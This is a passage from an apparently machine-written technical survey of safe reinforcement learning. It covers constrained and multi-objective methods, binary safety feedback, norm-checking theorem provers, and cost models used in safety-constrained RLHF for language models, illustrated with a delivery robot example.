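
Here $V_i(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total for reward $i$, and $V_i^*$ is the highest total that any safe policy can reach. When the positive constants $\mu$ and $\iota$ are both small, the formula is close to the largest weighted shortfall of $V_i(\pi)$ from $V_i^*$.

If the robot must keep to one route, the best safe totals in the example with battery life are 5 for deliveries and 5 for battery life. Middle matches the best total for deliveries and falls 1 short on battery life, while Slow falls 3 short on deliveries and matches the best total for battery life. With equal weights of 0.5, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for Middle and 1.5 for Slow, so Middle is the better choice. With weights of 0.2 for deliveries and 0.8 for battery life, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.8 for Middle and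 0.6 for Slow, so Slow is the better choice.

An ordinary weighted sum can produce ties between very different policies, as when Fast and Slow tie at a penalty of 40. But Li and colleagues prove that with their formula, if policies can randomise, all the best policies for any set of positive weights earn the same total of each reward. By varying the weights, the designers can reach every point on the safe front.

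To stay within the limit, the algorithm needs a policy that the designers already know to be safe, with an expected cost $c_0$ strictly below the limit $d$. Before each run, it calculates a cautious upper bound $U$ on the expected cost of the new policy it wants to try. If $U$ is above $d$, it uses the known safe policy for that run with probability

$$\psi = \frac{U - d}{U - c_0}$$

and the new policy otherwise. The average cost is then at most $d$, provided that the upper bound is correct.

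Suppose Slow is the known safe policy, Fast is the new one, and the limit is 0.10. The bound on Fast's risk starts at 1, because the robot has no data about it, and falls as the robot gathers more:

| Upper bound on Fast's risk | Share of trips on Slow | Actual average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 90% | 0.02 |
| 0.40 | 75% | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 50% | 0.10 |

The robot explores carefully at first and ends up with the coin toss. "Zero violation" here means that the expected cost of every policy stays within the limit, not that the robot never enters the room. The single-step version of the guarantee also limits an expected cost.

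Like the theorem on zero duality gap, the method can't handle a limit of zero, and limits close to zero are slow to learn under. If the known safe policy has no cost, the main term in the bound on the remaining loss of performance is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{d^2\sqrt{T}}$$

where $T$ is now the number of training episodes. Lowering the limit from 0.10 to 0.01 makes this term 100 times larger, so keeping the same guarantee takes 10,000 times as many episodes. The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions.

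Li and colleagues relax the requirement for a known safe policy in two ways. If the designers know a safe policy but not its cost, the agent can first run it repeatedly to estimate the cost, and the guarantee still holds. If they don't know any safe policy, the agent has to search for one and may break the limit while searching, but the total violation has a bound that doesn't grow with the length of later training.

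Another version explores safely before anyone has chosen the weights, then uses the stored data to calculate a policy for any weights. The managers can therefore decide later how to balance deliveries against battery life, but they must set the limit on entries before training starts.

### Advantages and costs of a front

A front with cost as an axis also lets the managers postpone setting the limit, and shows them what they would give up for each level of safety. Moving from Slow to Middle gains 3 per trip and adds 0.10 entries, a gain of 30 per additional entry. Moving from Middle to Fast gains 50 per additional entry. The front would also include Detour, the route with a risk of 0.001. Managers who had asked for strict priority or a limit of zero might never hear of it.

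Much of the training may go into policies that nobody can use. Suppose the designers train 11 policies with risks from 0 to 0.20 in steps of 0.02, and the managers then choose a limit of 0.05. Only three of the policies meet it. If each policy made 1,000 trips during training, the robot entered the room about 1,100 times, about 1,040 of them under the eight policies over the limit. In a simulator this wastes only computing time, but in the real building the robot has already made the entries that the constraint was meant to limit.

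Spreading a fixed amount of training over more policies can also make the front worse. In Liu and colleagues' test on Hopper with two objectives, starting with 11 policies gave a hypervolume of 1.32, compared with 1.39 for six. Doubling the training with six policies raised it to 1.45.

The front also leaves whoever selects the policy to enforce the hard constraint. A penalty of 50 per entry encourages the managers to decide whether an entry is worth it, which a hard constraint is supposed to rule out. If a busy month makes deliveries more valuable, someone can switch from Middle to Fast immediately, without retraining. The designers can prevent this by deleting every policy above the limit before anyone chooses. If a single network covers the whole front, there are no separate policies to delete, so they would have to restrict the inputs that produce the risky ones.

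Selecting from many policies also favours those that were lucky in testing. A policy with a true risk of 0.12 has about a one-in-three chance of entering the room ten times or fewer in 100 test trips, and so appearing to meet a limit of 0.10. If the set contains five such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 87%. The designers should therefore test the selected policy again on new trips.

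## Constraints that report only yes or no

The door sensor reports only whether the delivery robot entered the forbidden room on a trip. Over many trips, the fraction with an entry estimates the probability of an entry. This probability can serve as the expected cost in methods that use limits, strict priority or Pareto fronts.

Yes/no costs are common in the tasks used to test safe reinforcement learning. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated tasks, has five types of constraint. Three give only a yes or no at each step: whether the agent exceeds a speed limit, touches the ground with a restricted limb or leaves a permitted region. The cost for hazards is either yes/no or grows as the agent moves further into the hazard. Only the height constraint always has a graded cost. The Safety Gymnasium tasks that Wagner and colleagues used count similar events, such as touching or displacing a hazard,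 on scales that vary from task to task.

### From flags to a probability

If the sensor produces a flag at every step, the sum over a trip is the number of steps the robot spent in the room. The sum is 1 for a robot that crosses a corner of the room in one step and 30 for a robot that stays for 30 steps.

An agent that receives only one label for the whole run learns less. If someone marks a run of 200 steps as unsafe, the label doesn't identify the step responsible. *TraCeS* (2025) uses labels on whole runs to learn how much each step contributed to the violation.

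An agent can also learn to predict the probability of a violation from its current position. *Assured RL* (2020) calculates it one step at a time:

$$P(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[d + P(s',a')\big]$$

Here $P(s,a)$ is the probability of ever violating the constraint after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The flag $d$ is 1 only at the first violation, and later violations don't count. Take the crowded corridor, where passers-by push the robot into the room with probability 0.05 before it chooses a route. If it then takes Middle, the probability of at least one entry is

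$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.145$$

The expected number of entries is slightly higher, at 0.15, because a few trips contain two.

### What the average doesn't recover

A robot that passes five centimetres from the forbidden room gets the same 0 as one that stays three metres away. If the simulator already calculates the distance to the room, the designers can record that distance instead of the yes-or-no flag.

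A graded cost may not give any warning before the first violation. The height cost in *CRAX* grows as the agent rises above a threshold, but is zero everywhere below it, so an agent just under the threshold has the same cost as one on the ground. Le Digabel and Wild call a constraint "fully quantifiable" only if a measure exists on both sides of the boundary. For the delivery robot, the distance to the door would supply the missing measure on the permitted side.

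Rare violations also make training difficult. Suppose a policy has a risk of 0.001 per trip, twice the limit of 0.0005, and the program updates the multiplier after every 100 trips. About 90% of these batches contain no entries, so the program lowers the multiplier even though the policy breaks the limit. The flags in a clean batch also don't show which actions were riskier. When a batch contains one entry, the estimated risk is 0.01, ten times the true value, and the multiplier rises by 19 times as much as it falls after a clean batch. The estimates are correct on average, but the agent gets a useful signal in only about one in ten updates.

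### Classification instead of interpolation

Suppose the robot tips over above some unknown speed. A tilt sensor might record 4 degrees at 0.5 metres per second and 8 degrees at 1.0. If tilt grows in proportion to speed and the robot falls at 20 degrees, the limit is 2.5 metres per second. The designers can calculate this without the robot ever falling.

If the robot records only whether it fell, the two trips show that speeds of 0.5 and 1.0 are safe, but give no information about higher speeds. If the robot has also fallen at 3.0, the limit lies somewhere between 1.0 and 3.0. The learner has no curve to extend, so it needs a classifier to separate safe speeds from unsafe ones. Testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time would narrow it to less than 0.1 in five more trips, but the robot would fall on some of them unless the limit were close to 3.0.

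*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) illustrates the same problem with a boundary that the learner knows to be linear. Noisy numerical readings leave the learner uncertain only about a narrow strip, but even noiseless yes/no labels leave it uncertain about everything between the safe and unsafe examples.

### Asking a person for labels

Bennett and colleagues use yes/no labels because people find them easier to give than numbers. Their example is a cleaning robot that must not fall down the stairs, run over electrical cords or vacuum up its owner's possessions. Between runs, the owner labels the robot's actions as safe or unsafe, so nobody has to supervise it while it works.

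Their algorithm, SABRE, starts with a set of candidate safety rules and a policy that the designers know to be safe, such as standing still. It then works as follows:

1. It discards every candidate rule that contradicts a label.
2. It finds the policies that are safe under all the remaining rules, and uses only these.
3. Among them, it looks for a policy that takes the robot to places where the remaining rules disagree about some action.
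4. The robot follows that policy for several runs, and the owner then labels the disputed actions in the states it visited.
5. After enough rounds, SABRE trains a final policy on the task reward, again using only policies that every remaining rule counts as safe.

The owner labels actions that the robot hasn't taken. For example, the robot can stop at the top of the stairs, and the owner can mark "forward" as unsafe without letting it fall. This works only if the owner knows whether the action is safe, and few owners could say whether their robot would tip over at 2 metres per second.

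Bennett and colleagues prove that SABRE never takes an unsafe action, during training or afterwards, as long as the true rule is among the candidates and the starting policy is safe. With high probability, the final policy also earns nearly as much reward as the best safe policy. Halving the permitted shortfall in reward at least doubles the bound on the number of runs, but adds only a fixed amount to the bound on the number of labels.

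Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in an experiment they describe as a proof of concept. The problem was small, with four actions and five steps per run. The agent could learn about safety quickly on a path with little reward, or more slowly on a path with more reward. Across 7,000 runs, SABRE took no unsafe actions and ended with a nearly optimal policy. It requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. An ordinary algorithm that ignored safety earned about as much in the end but took many unsafe actions.

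The guarantee fails if none of the candidate rules is correct. Suppose all the candidates depend only on speed, but the robot tips over more easily with a full tray. If the owner labels only trips with an empty tray, the remaining rules may all classify 2 metres per second as safe. SABRE then requests no more labels, and the robot may fall when its tray is full. Bennett and colleagues call this dependence on their assumptions a major limitation.

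### When no safe action is left

A known safe policy isn't always available. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall. No action is safe at that point, so the driver has to avoid getting there.

Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, turns the yes/no labels into a score. It assumes that the probability that an action is safe is

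$$\Pr(\text{safe}) = \frac{e^{f}}{1+e^{f}}$$

where $f$ is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from the wall. The agent learns the weights from the labels. A score of 0 means a 50% chance that the action is safe, a score of 3 about 95%, and a score of 7 about 99.9%. The score can therefore fall gradually as the car approaches the wall, which gives the warning that the flag lacks. The warning is only as good as the features and the assumed formula.

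Before acting, the agent calculates a cautious estimate of the score and subtracts the most that the score could fall before the end of the run. It acts only if the result is above a threshold. Part of the fall could happen even under a conservative policy, such as driving slowly at a constant speed, and the rest depends on how far the agent departs from that policy. A multiplier adjusts how far it may depart. For a 50-step run to be safe with 95% probability, each step must be about 99.9% safe.

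The proof assumes features that change smoothly from one state to the next and a known conservative policy that keeps the state from changing much in a single step. It allows for randomness and doesn't require the agent to know how its actions affect the environment.

Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL on 100 randomly generated 20×20 grids, where the agent moved in the intended direction 80% of the time. They measured reward relative to that of an agent that ignored safety.

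| Agent | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.32 | 23.2 |
| Ignores safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Linear model of safety | 0.73 | 18.3 |
| Checks only the next action | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

The most useful comparison is between the last two agents. Looking ahead to the end of the run removed the remaining violations but reduced the reward by about 12%. But the program generated the safety labels from the same type of formula that LoBiSaRL assumes, so the test doesn't show how the agent would behave if the formula were wrong.

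### Removing actions from the choice

If a program can check a rule before the agent acts, the rule doesn't need to be an objective. The program can remove the forbidden actions, and the agent chooses among the rest using only the task reward. For example, if the delivery robot has a map, the software can delete every move that leads directly into the forbidden room. The robot then can't choose such a move, however large the reward, and the designers don't need to set a cost function, limit or weight.

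Deleting a move controls what the robot chooses, but not everything that happens to it. If people push the robot through the door while it is on Fast, deleting the move "drive into the room" doesn't prevent that. The designers have to delete Fast itself, and they can do that only if they know that Fast carries this risk.

An agent can learn from experience which actions to delete. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) begins with a rule for choosing between fixed options, which is to drop an option the first time it causes damage. An option with a damage probability of $p$ lasts for $1/p$ tries on average. The delivery robot would drop Fast after an average of five trips and Middle after ten, and it would never drop Slow. It would enter the room exactly twice while eliminating Fast and Middle. But it would take an average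 of 1,000 trips to drop Detour, which has a risk of 0.001.

For tasks with many steps, they keep a table $B(s,a)$ that starts at 0 for every action in every state. After each step, the program updates it with the flag $d$:

$$B(s,a) \leftarrow B(s,a) + \ln(1-d) + \max_{a'} B(s',a')$$

If the step causes damage, $d$ is 1 and $\ln(1-d)$ is minus infinity, which makes the entry minus infinity too. The agent never takes that action in that state again. The last term also removes any action that leads to a state where no permitted actions remain. In the car example, the agent would first remove the actions that end in a crash and then, step by step, the actions that made the crash unavoidable.

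The table doesn't depend on task reward, so a designer can change the reward without relearning the table. Castellano and colleagues prove that the program finds every unsafe action in a finite number of steps on average, if there are finitely many states and it can try any action in any state. The bound is larger when damage appears several steps after the action that caused it. The agent has to cause some damage during training to learn, which Castellano and colleagues call unavoidable without a model of the environment. SABRE avoids this damage only because a person supplies the answers.

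If the managers allow some risk, one entry isn't enough to rule out a route, so Castellano and colleagues use a running statistical test. With a limit of 0.10, the designers might compare a risk of 0.10 with a clearly acceptable risk of 0.05. Each entry adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to a total, and each clean trip subtracts about 0.054. The robot drops the route when the total reaches about 3, which keeps the chance of dropping a route with a risk of 0.05 or less below 5%. It would drop Fast after 31 to 39 trips on average. It would also eventually drop Middle, after 145 to 179 trips on average, even though Middle exactly meets the limit, because the 5% bound covers only routes that are clearly safer than the limit.

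### A fixed number of violations

A second paper by the same group allows a fixed number of violations per run, and no run may ever exceed it. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, include the remaining allowance in the agent's state. They then calculate the smallest allowance that each action needs:

$$k(s,a) = \max_{s'}\Big[v(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k(s',a')\Big]$$

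Here $v$ is 1 if the move from $s$ to $s'$ could cause a violation and 0 otherwise. The maximum covers every possible next state. The agent may take an action only if it has at least $k(s,a)$ violations left.

In a ten-trip shift, Fast needs an allowance of 1, because the robot can take Slow after the first entry. If every trip begins in the crowded corridor, even a robot that always takes Slow needs an allowance of 10, because it could be pushed into the room on all ten trips. The probability of ten entries is about one in ten trillion, and the average is only half an entry per shift. But no smaller allowance can be guaranteed, because the formula depends only on which outcomes are possible.

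Ignoring the probabilities makes learning easier, since the agent only has to see each possible outcome once. With 100 states, four actions and no outcome rarer than 1%, about 1,430 samples of each action in each state are enough to find every outcome with 95% probability. This sampling requires a simulator that can start from any state. If some outcomes are as rare as 0.1%, the agent needs ten times as many samples, and missing an outcome may make a dangerous action look safe.

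Castellano and colleagues compare this constraint with a limit on average damage in a problem with two actions. One earns a reward of 1 and causes one unit of damage, and the other ends the run. With an allowance of 5, the best policy causes exactly five units of damage in every run. With an average limit of 5, the best policy without memory takes the damaging action with probability 5/6. Its average reward is the same, but about a third of its runs cause more than five units of damage and 13% cause more than ten.

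### A theorem prover as the flag

Some rules are too complicated to check with a sensor or a list of forbidden places. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical statements, to decide whether an action breaks a system of norms. Some norms state what the agent must, must not or may do, and the others state that one thing counts as another. The logic also allows exceptions, so a specific permission can override a general prohibition.

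At each step, a program turns the current situation into a list of facts and adds the norms. If the prover can derive that the chosen action is forbidden, the agent receives a penalty, and otherwise it receives 0. The penalty is a second objective, separate from the task reward.

Neufeld tested this on a small version of Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats food pellets and avoids a ghost. After eating a "power pellet", Pac-Man can eat the ghost for 200 extra points. Under the norms, Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. Other norms specify which moves count as eating the ghost. None of the norms directly forbids eating ghosts, but the prover can derive that prohibition from them.

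Two agents learned with the penalty. One used a weighted sum of the two objectives, and the other used thresholded lexicographic Q-learning with a threshold of zero, which gives the norms strict priority. An ordinary Q-learning agent learned from the score alone. Neufeld also tested each agent with a monitor that used the same norms to remove forbidden actions during play. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

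| Agent | Monitor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Weighted sum | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Strict priority | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Ordinary | yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0.0 |
| Weighted sum | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |
| Strict priority | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The penalty alone reduced the number of ghosts eaten by about five-sixths, but the agents still ate about one ghost every seven games. With the monitor, the same agents ate almost none and won more games, so their policy without it was well short of the best possible one. The theory describes the policy with the fewest violations, which the training had not found.

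The monitor alone eliminated violations but ruined the ordinary agent's play, because the agent had learned to rely on eating the ghost. Neufeld compares this to a car that learns a road is private only when it reaches the entrance, and then has to turn back. An agent trained with the penalty can choose a permitted route from the start. With both methods, Pac-Man ate a ghost only once in 1,000 games, when he accidentally collided with it just as he ate the power pellet.

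### Why the size of the penalty doesn't matter

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies comply best with the norms. Changing the penalty from 1 to 100 multiplies every policy's total penalty by 100, so the policies' ranking stays the same. For the delivery robot, Slow has the lowest total whether the penalty for an entry is 1 or 100.

Under strict priority, the designers therefore don't have to choose a penalty. With a weighted sum, they still need a suitable weight. The robot takes Slow only if the weight times the penalty is above 40, so the weight must exceed 40 with a penalty of 1, or 0.4 with a penalty of 100. Neufeld uses an existing method to find a weight that works. The Pac-Man tests used a single penalty size, so the evidence that size doesn't matter comes from the proof.

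### When one breach is worse than another

The flag that makes the size of the penalty irrelevant also makes all breaches count the same. Neufeld discusses rules that apply only after the agent has broken another rule. For example, the delivery robot might be required to wait for people to leave a corridor and, if it doesn't wait, to sound its horn. Driving through with the horn is clearly better than driving through silently, but the prover flags both as violations because the robot should have waited, so both get the same penalty. If sounding the horn slows the robot down even slightly, a robot that doesn't wait will drive through silently.

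Conflicts between norms cause a similar problem. If a norm that requires an action overrides one that forbids it, the prover classifies the action as fully compliant, and the agent gets no penalty for breaking the weaker norm. This is reasonable if the conflict was outside the agent's control, but less so if the agent caused it, because the agent then has no incentive to avoid causing it again.

Neufeld suggests larger penalties for actions that violate more norms. An earlier version of the monitor already scores actions this way when no permitted action is left. But if the score is the number of norms broken, two minor breaches count as worse than one serious breach. Ranking them properly requires someone to judge how serious each breach is.

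## Learning a cost from human judgement

No sensor can detect violations of a rule such as "do not humiliate the customer", and nobody can write a list of norms complete enough for a theorem prover. But people can recognise violations, so designers can collect human judgements on many examples and use them to train a cost model. The model predicts how people would judge new examples and outputs a number that can serve as the cost.

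Most of this work concerns language models, programs that write text in reply to a prompt. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model is the agent, and its policy gives the probability of each possible answer to a prompt.

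### Separate questions about help and harm

A rater who can only pick the better of two answers has to decide for themselves how to weigh helpfulness against harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer follows the request better, but a refusal is less harmful. The rater's choice depends on how much weight they give each, and nobody records that weighting.

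Safe RLHF collects the two judgements separately:

1. Raters label each answer as safe or harmful. An answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories.
2. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harm.
3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons. A cost model learns from the harm comparisons and the safety labels.
4. Reinforcement learning maximises average reward within a limit on average cost, using a Lagrange multiplier.

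The cost model learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit the judgements. Let $C_1$ be the cost it gives to the more harmful answer in a pair and $C_2$ the cost it gives to the other. For each answer, $s$ is $+1$ if raters labelled it harmful and $-1$ if they labelled it safe. The loss for the pair is

$$-\ln\sigma(C_1 - C_2) - \ln\sigma(s_1 C_1) - \ln\sigma(s_2 C_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

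Suppose a customer asks why a discount code doesn't work. Answer 1 is "Most people manage to type six letters", and answer 2 is "The fourth character is a zero". Raters label the first harmful and the second safe, and they judge the first to be worse. The loss then depends on the two costs as follows:

| Costs of answers 1 and 2 | Comparison | Label of answer 1 | Label of answer 2 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
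| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 3.75 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| 2 and −1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

The first row has the answers in the wrong order. The second has them in the right order, but both costs are above zero, so the model still classes the helpful answer as harmful. The labels determine where zero should be, because subtracting 3 from both costs would leave the comparison term unchanged.

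Dai and colleagues explain the label terms by imagining an answer exactly on the boundary, with a cost of zero. A "harmful" label means that an answer is worse than this imaginary one. A cost of $C$ therefore implies a probability of $\sigma(C)$ that a rater would label the answer harmful. This probability is 88% for a cost of 2 and 27% for a cost of −1.

In 2023, Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. After each round they gathered new answers and labels and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. According to their raters, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. They also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, in place of the adjustable multiplier. Very high and very low weights sacrificed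 one objective for the other, and moderate weights improved the model less than the multiplier did.

### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

Dai and colleagues first require every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they limit the average cost instead. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) show that safe answers can then offset harmful ones, which they call "safety compensation". If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though half the answers are harmful.

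An average limit of zero rules out violations for the delivery robot because its cost is never negative. A learned cost can be negative, so a very cautious answer to one user can offset a harmful answer to another in the average.

Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, changes every negative cost to zero before averaging. In their example, the costs become 0 and 5, and the average of 2.5 exceeds the limit. In each update, safe answers affect the policy only through their reward, while harmful ones also receive a penalty. The penalty's weight rises up to a cap as long as any harmful answers appear, and it never falls. Once the weight reaches the cap, RePO penalizes cost above zero at a fixed rate, so a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty for a harmful answer.

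They tested two small language models. The table shows the share of safe answers according to the cost model and according to GPT-4, a separate language model from OpenAI:

| Model and training | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 41.59% | 21.98% |
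| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | 91.46% | 68.60% |

RePO produced safe answers more often than Safe RLHF by both measures, and the reward model scored its answers as more helpful than those of the original Alpaca-7B. But GPT-4 judged more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe, so RePO was far from meeting the constraint on every answer.

### Limits on confidence, the worst answers and every answer

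Later methods make the limit stricter in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a test after training. Its method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts and uses the trained model's answers to them to calculate an upper bound on the model's average cost. If the bound is above the limit, HC-RLHF returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. During training, it aims for a lower average cost than the limit requires, so that the model is likely to pass.

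In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. A method that failed 10% of the time would have had a 4% chance of no failures in 30 trials. GPT-4 compared HC-RLHF's answers to 100 prompts with Safe RLHF's, and judged HC-RLHF's less harmful on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29.

The guarantee still covers only the average. Suppose the test uses 4,000 answers with an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. At 90% confidence, the upper bound is

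$$-0.5 + 1.28 \times \frac{10}{\sqrt{4000}} \approx -0.30$$

so the model passes a limit of zero. If the costs follow a normal distribution, 48% of its answers have a cost above zero. Chittepu and colleagues also leave the two label terms out of the loss, so nothing in the cost model's training ties zero to what raters consider acceptable. In the discount code example, costs of 4 and 1 would fit as well as 2 and −1. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test.

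Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of costs. Their method, RAD, ranks the costs of the new model's answers from lowest to highest and does the same for the model before reinforcement learning. Ideally, the new model's cost is no higher than the old model's at any rank. In training, however, the constraint averages the improvements across ranks and counts any deterioration as zero. Suppose the old model's four costs are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the new model's are −22, −21, 1 and 5. The improvements are 20, 20, 0 and 0, which average 10. The new model therefore satisfies a required improvement of 10, although the highest cost has risen from 2 to 5. Chittepu and colleagues say that such deteriorations typically shrink towards zero as training converges. A designer can also give more weight to the highest costs. If only the worst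 quarter of answers counts, the new model in this example fails.

The seven trained versions of RAD use different weights. According to the cost model, 97% of answers were safe for the version that counts only the worst answers, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. The version with equal weights reached 92% and the one that uses a single rank reached 88%, so not every version was safer than Safe RLHF. The version that counts only the worst answers also lost to Safe RLHF on helpfulness more often than it won.

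On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training, another language model judged this version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%. The difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. A version that weights high costs more gradually did better, with 28.0% of comparisons judged less harmful and 19.9% more harmful.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a method that controls a language model while it writes instead of retraining it. InferenceGuard gives each answer a cost budget and subtracts the cost of the text so far. It repeatedly generates several possible continuations and keeps those with the best predicted result. If a continuation uses up the budget, or a small trained network predicts that it will, InferenceGuard gives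 it a large penalty.

Ji and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this procedure stays within the budget with probability one, if any policy can. The proof assumes that costs are never negative, so safe text later in an answer can't restore the budget. The practical version, which searches only a limited number of continuations, kept 91.04% of answers within the budget for Alpaca-7B and 100% for Beaver-v3, the model from the third round of Safe RLHF. The same cost model guided the search and judged the answers, so the guarantee concerns that model's score. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, for future work.

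Other work uses the same judgements in other ways. *Safe RLHF-V* extends the method to prompts with images. *BSO* (2026) describes SafeDPO, a method that needs only the safety labels, not a cost score. If raters preferred a harmful answer to a safe one, SafeDPO swaps the two before training. The safe answer then wins however helpful the other one is, which gives safety strict priority within each such pair. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a cost model chooses the safe and harmful answers for training. When none of the available answers has a negative cost, the method accepts one with a cost slightly above zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text.

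### Inferring a constraint from what people avoid

Designers may also have records of people who already follow the rule. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the constraint from such demonstrations. It usually assumes that the designers know the task reward, so that they can tell when the demonstrators passed up something better. A typical method alternates between two steps:

1. It trains an agent to earn reward under the current estimate of the constraint.
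2. It compares the agent's behaviour with the demonstrations and changes the estimate to make the demonstrations more likely. In effect, it discourages rewarding behaviour that the demonstrators avoid.

The procedure stops when the agent behaves like the demonstrators. In the version that *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, a neural network gives each run a score between 0 and 1. For constraints that allow some violations, the score estimates the probability that the run is acceptable.

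Suppose human operators drive the delivery robot and always take Middle. The designers know that Fast earns more, so something must be stopping the operators from taking it. Three constraints explain this equally well, but they disagree about a new route, Shortcut, which earns 8, has a risk of 0.12 and avoids the main corridor:

| Possible constraint | Fast | Middle | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
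| At most 0.10 entries per trip | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| At most 0.15 entries per trip | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Keep out of the main corridor, which only Fast uses | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

More trips on Middle wouldn't help the designers choose between these. They would need to see what the operators do when offered a route like Shortcut, or ask them.

According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the usual solution is to choose the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. Here that means forbidding only Fast. This avoids inventing rules, but it permits anything the demonstrators had no reason to do. If the robot never has a delivery for the boiler room, nobody will drive there, and the records can't show whether the room is forbidden. The learned constraint will then allow any delivery there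 that someone later adds.

A mistake in the task reward can also create a false constraint. The operators might take Middle because its floor is smoother and the packages arrive undamaged. If the designers left package damage out of the reward, the method will infer that Fast is forbidden. Conversely, *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that behaviour reveals less about the reward when a constraint restricts that behaviour. If Fast is forbidden, for example, the operators would behave the same way whether it earned 10 or 1,000.

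For "do not humiliate the customer", the demonstrations could be transcripts from considerate staff. The transcripts might show that staff never joke about a customer's mistakes, but not whether this is because they consider such jokes humiliating or because they follow a script without them.

### What the number means

In Dai and colleagues' study, raters agreed with each other on safety 66.53% of the time. This is better than the 61.65% for a single overall preference, but it still leaves many disputed cases. Suppose 30% of raters would label a reply harmful. Considering only the labels, the best-fitting cost is

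$$\ln\frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx -0.85$$

This cost is below zero, so the reply counts as safe even though three raters in ten object to it. A cost of zero corresponds to an even split among the raters. If the designers want to reject any reply that more than 10% of raters would label harmful, they should set the cut-off at about −2.2. This cut-off works only if the model's probabilities are accurate and the raters resemble the customers. If the people who feel humiliated belong to a small group, a representative sample of raters may outvote them every time.

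When a model learns costs from comparisons alone, the difference between two answers' costs reflects how many raters agree on which is worse, not how much worse it is. The difference is 2.2 if 90% of raters consider one answer worse, and 4.6 if 99% do. A mild insult that everyone notices can therefore be further in cost from a polite reply than a serious threat that many raters miss. This makes offsetting even harder to justify, because a cost of −10 doesn't represent twice as much good as a cost of 5 represents harm.

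Raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons don't establish how costs for different prompts relate. The labels show whether an answer's cost should be above or below zero, but give little information about how far. A limit from one study may therefore be trivial or impossible to meet with another cost model. In the RAD experiments, for example, Safe RLHF had a limit of −10 because the starting model's average cost was about 0.

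A cost model makes mistakes even on test data similar to its training data. The one Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.83% of answers correctly as safe or harmful, and put 70.44% of pairs in the right order. Its accuracy on other kinds of conversation could be lower. Their method also covers only single exchanges, so it could miss an agent that gradually humiliates a customer through replies that each seem harmless.

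### When training finds the mistakes

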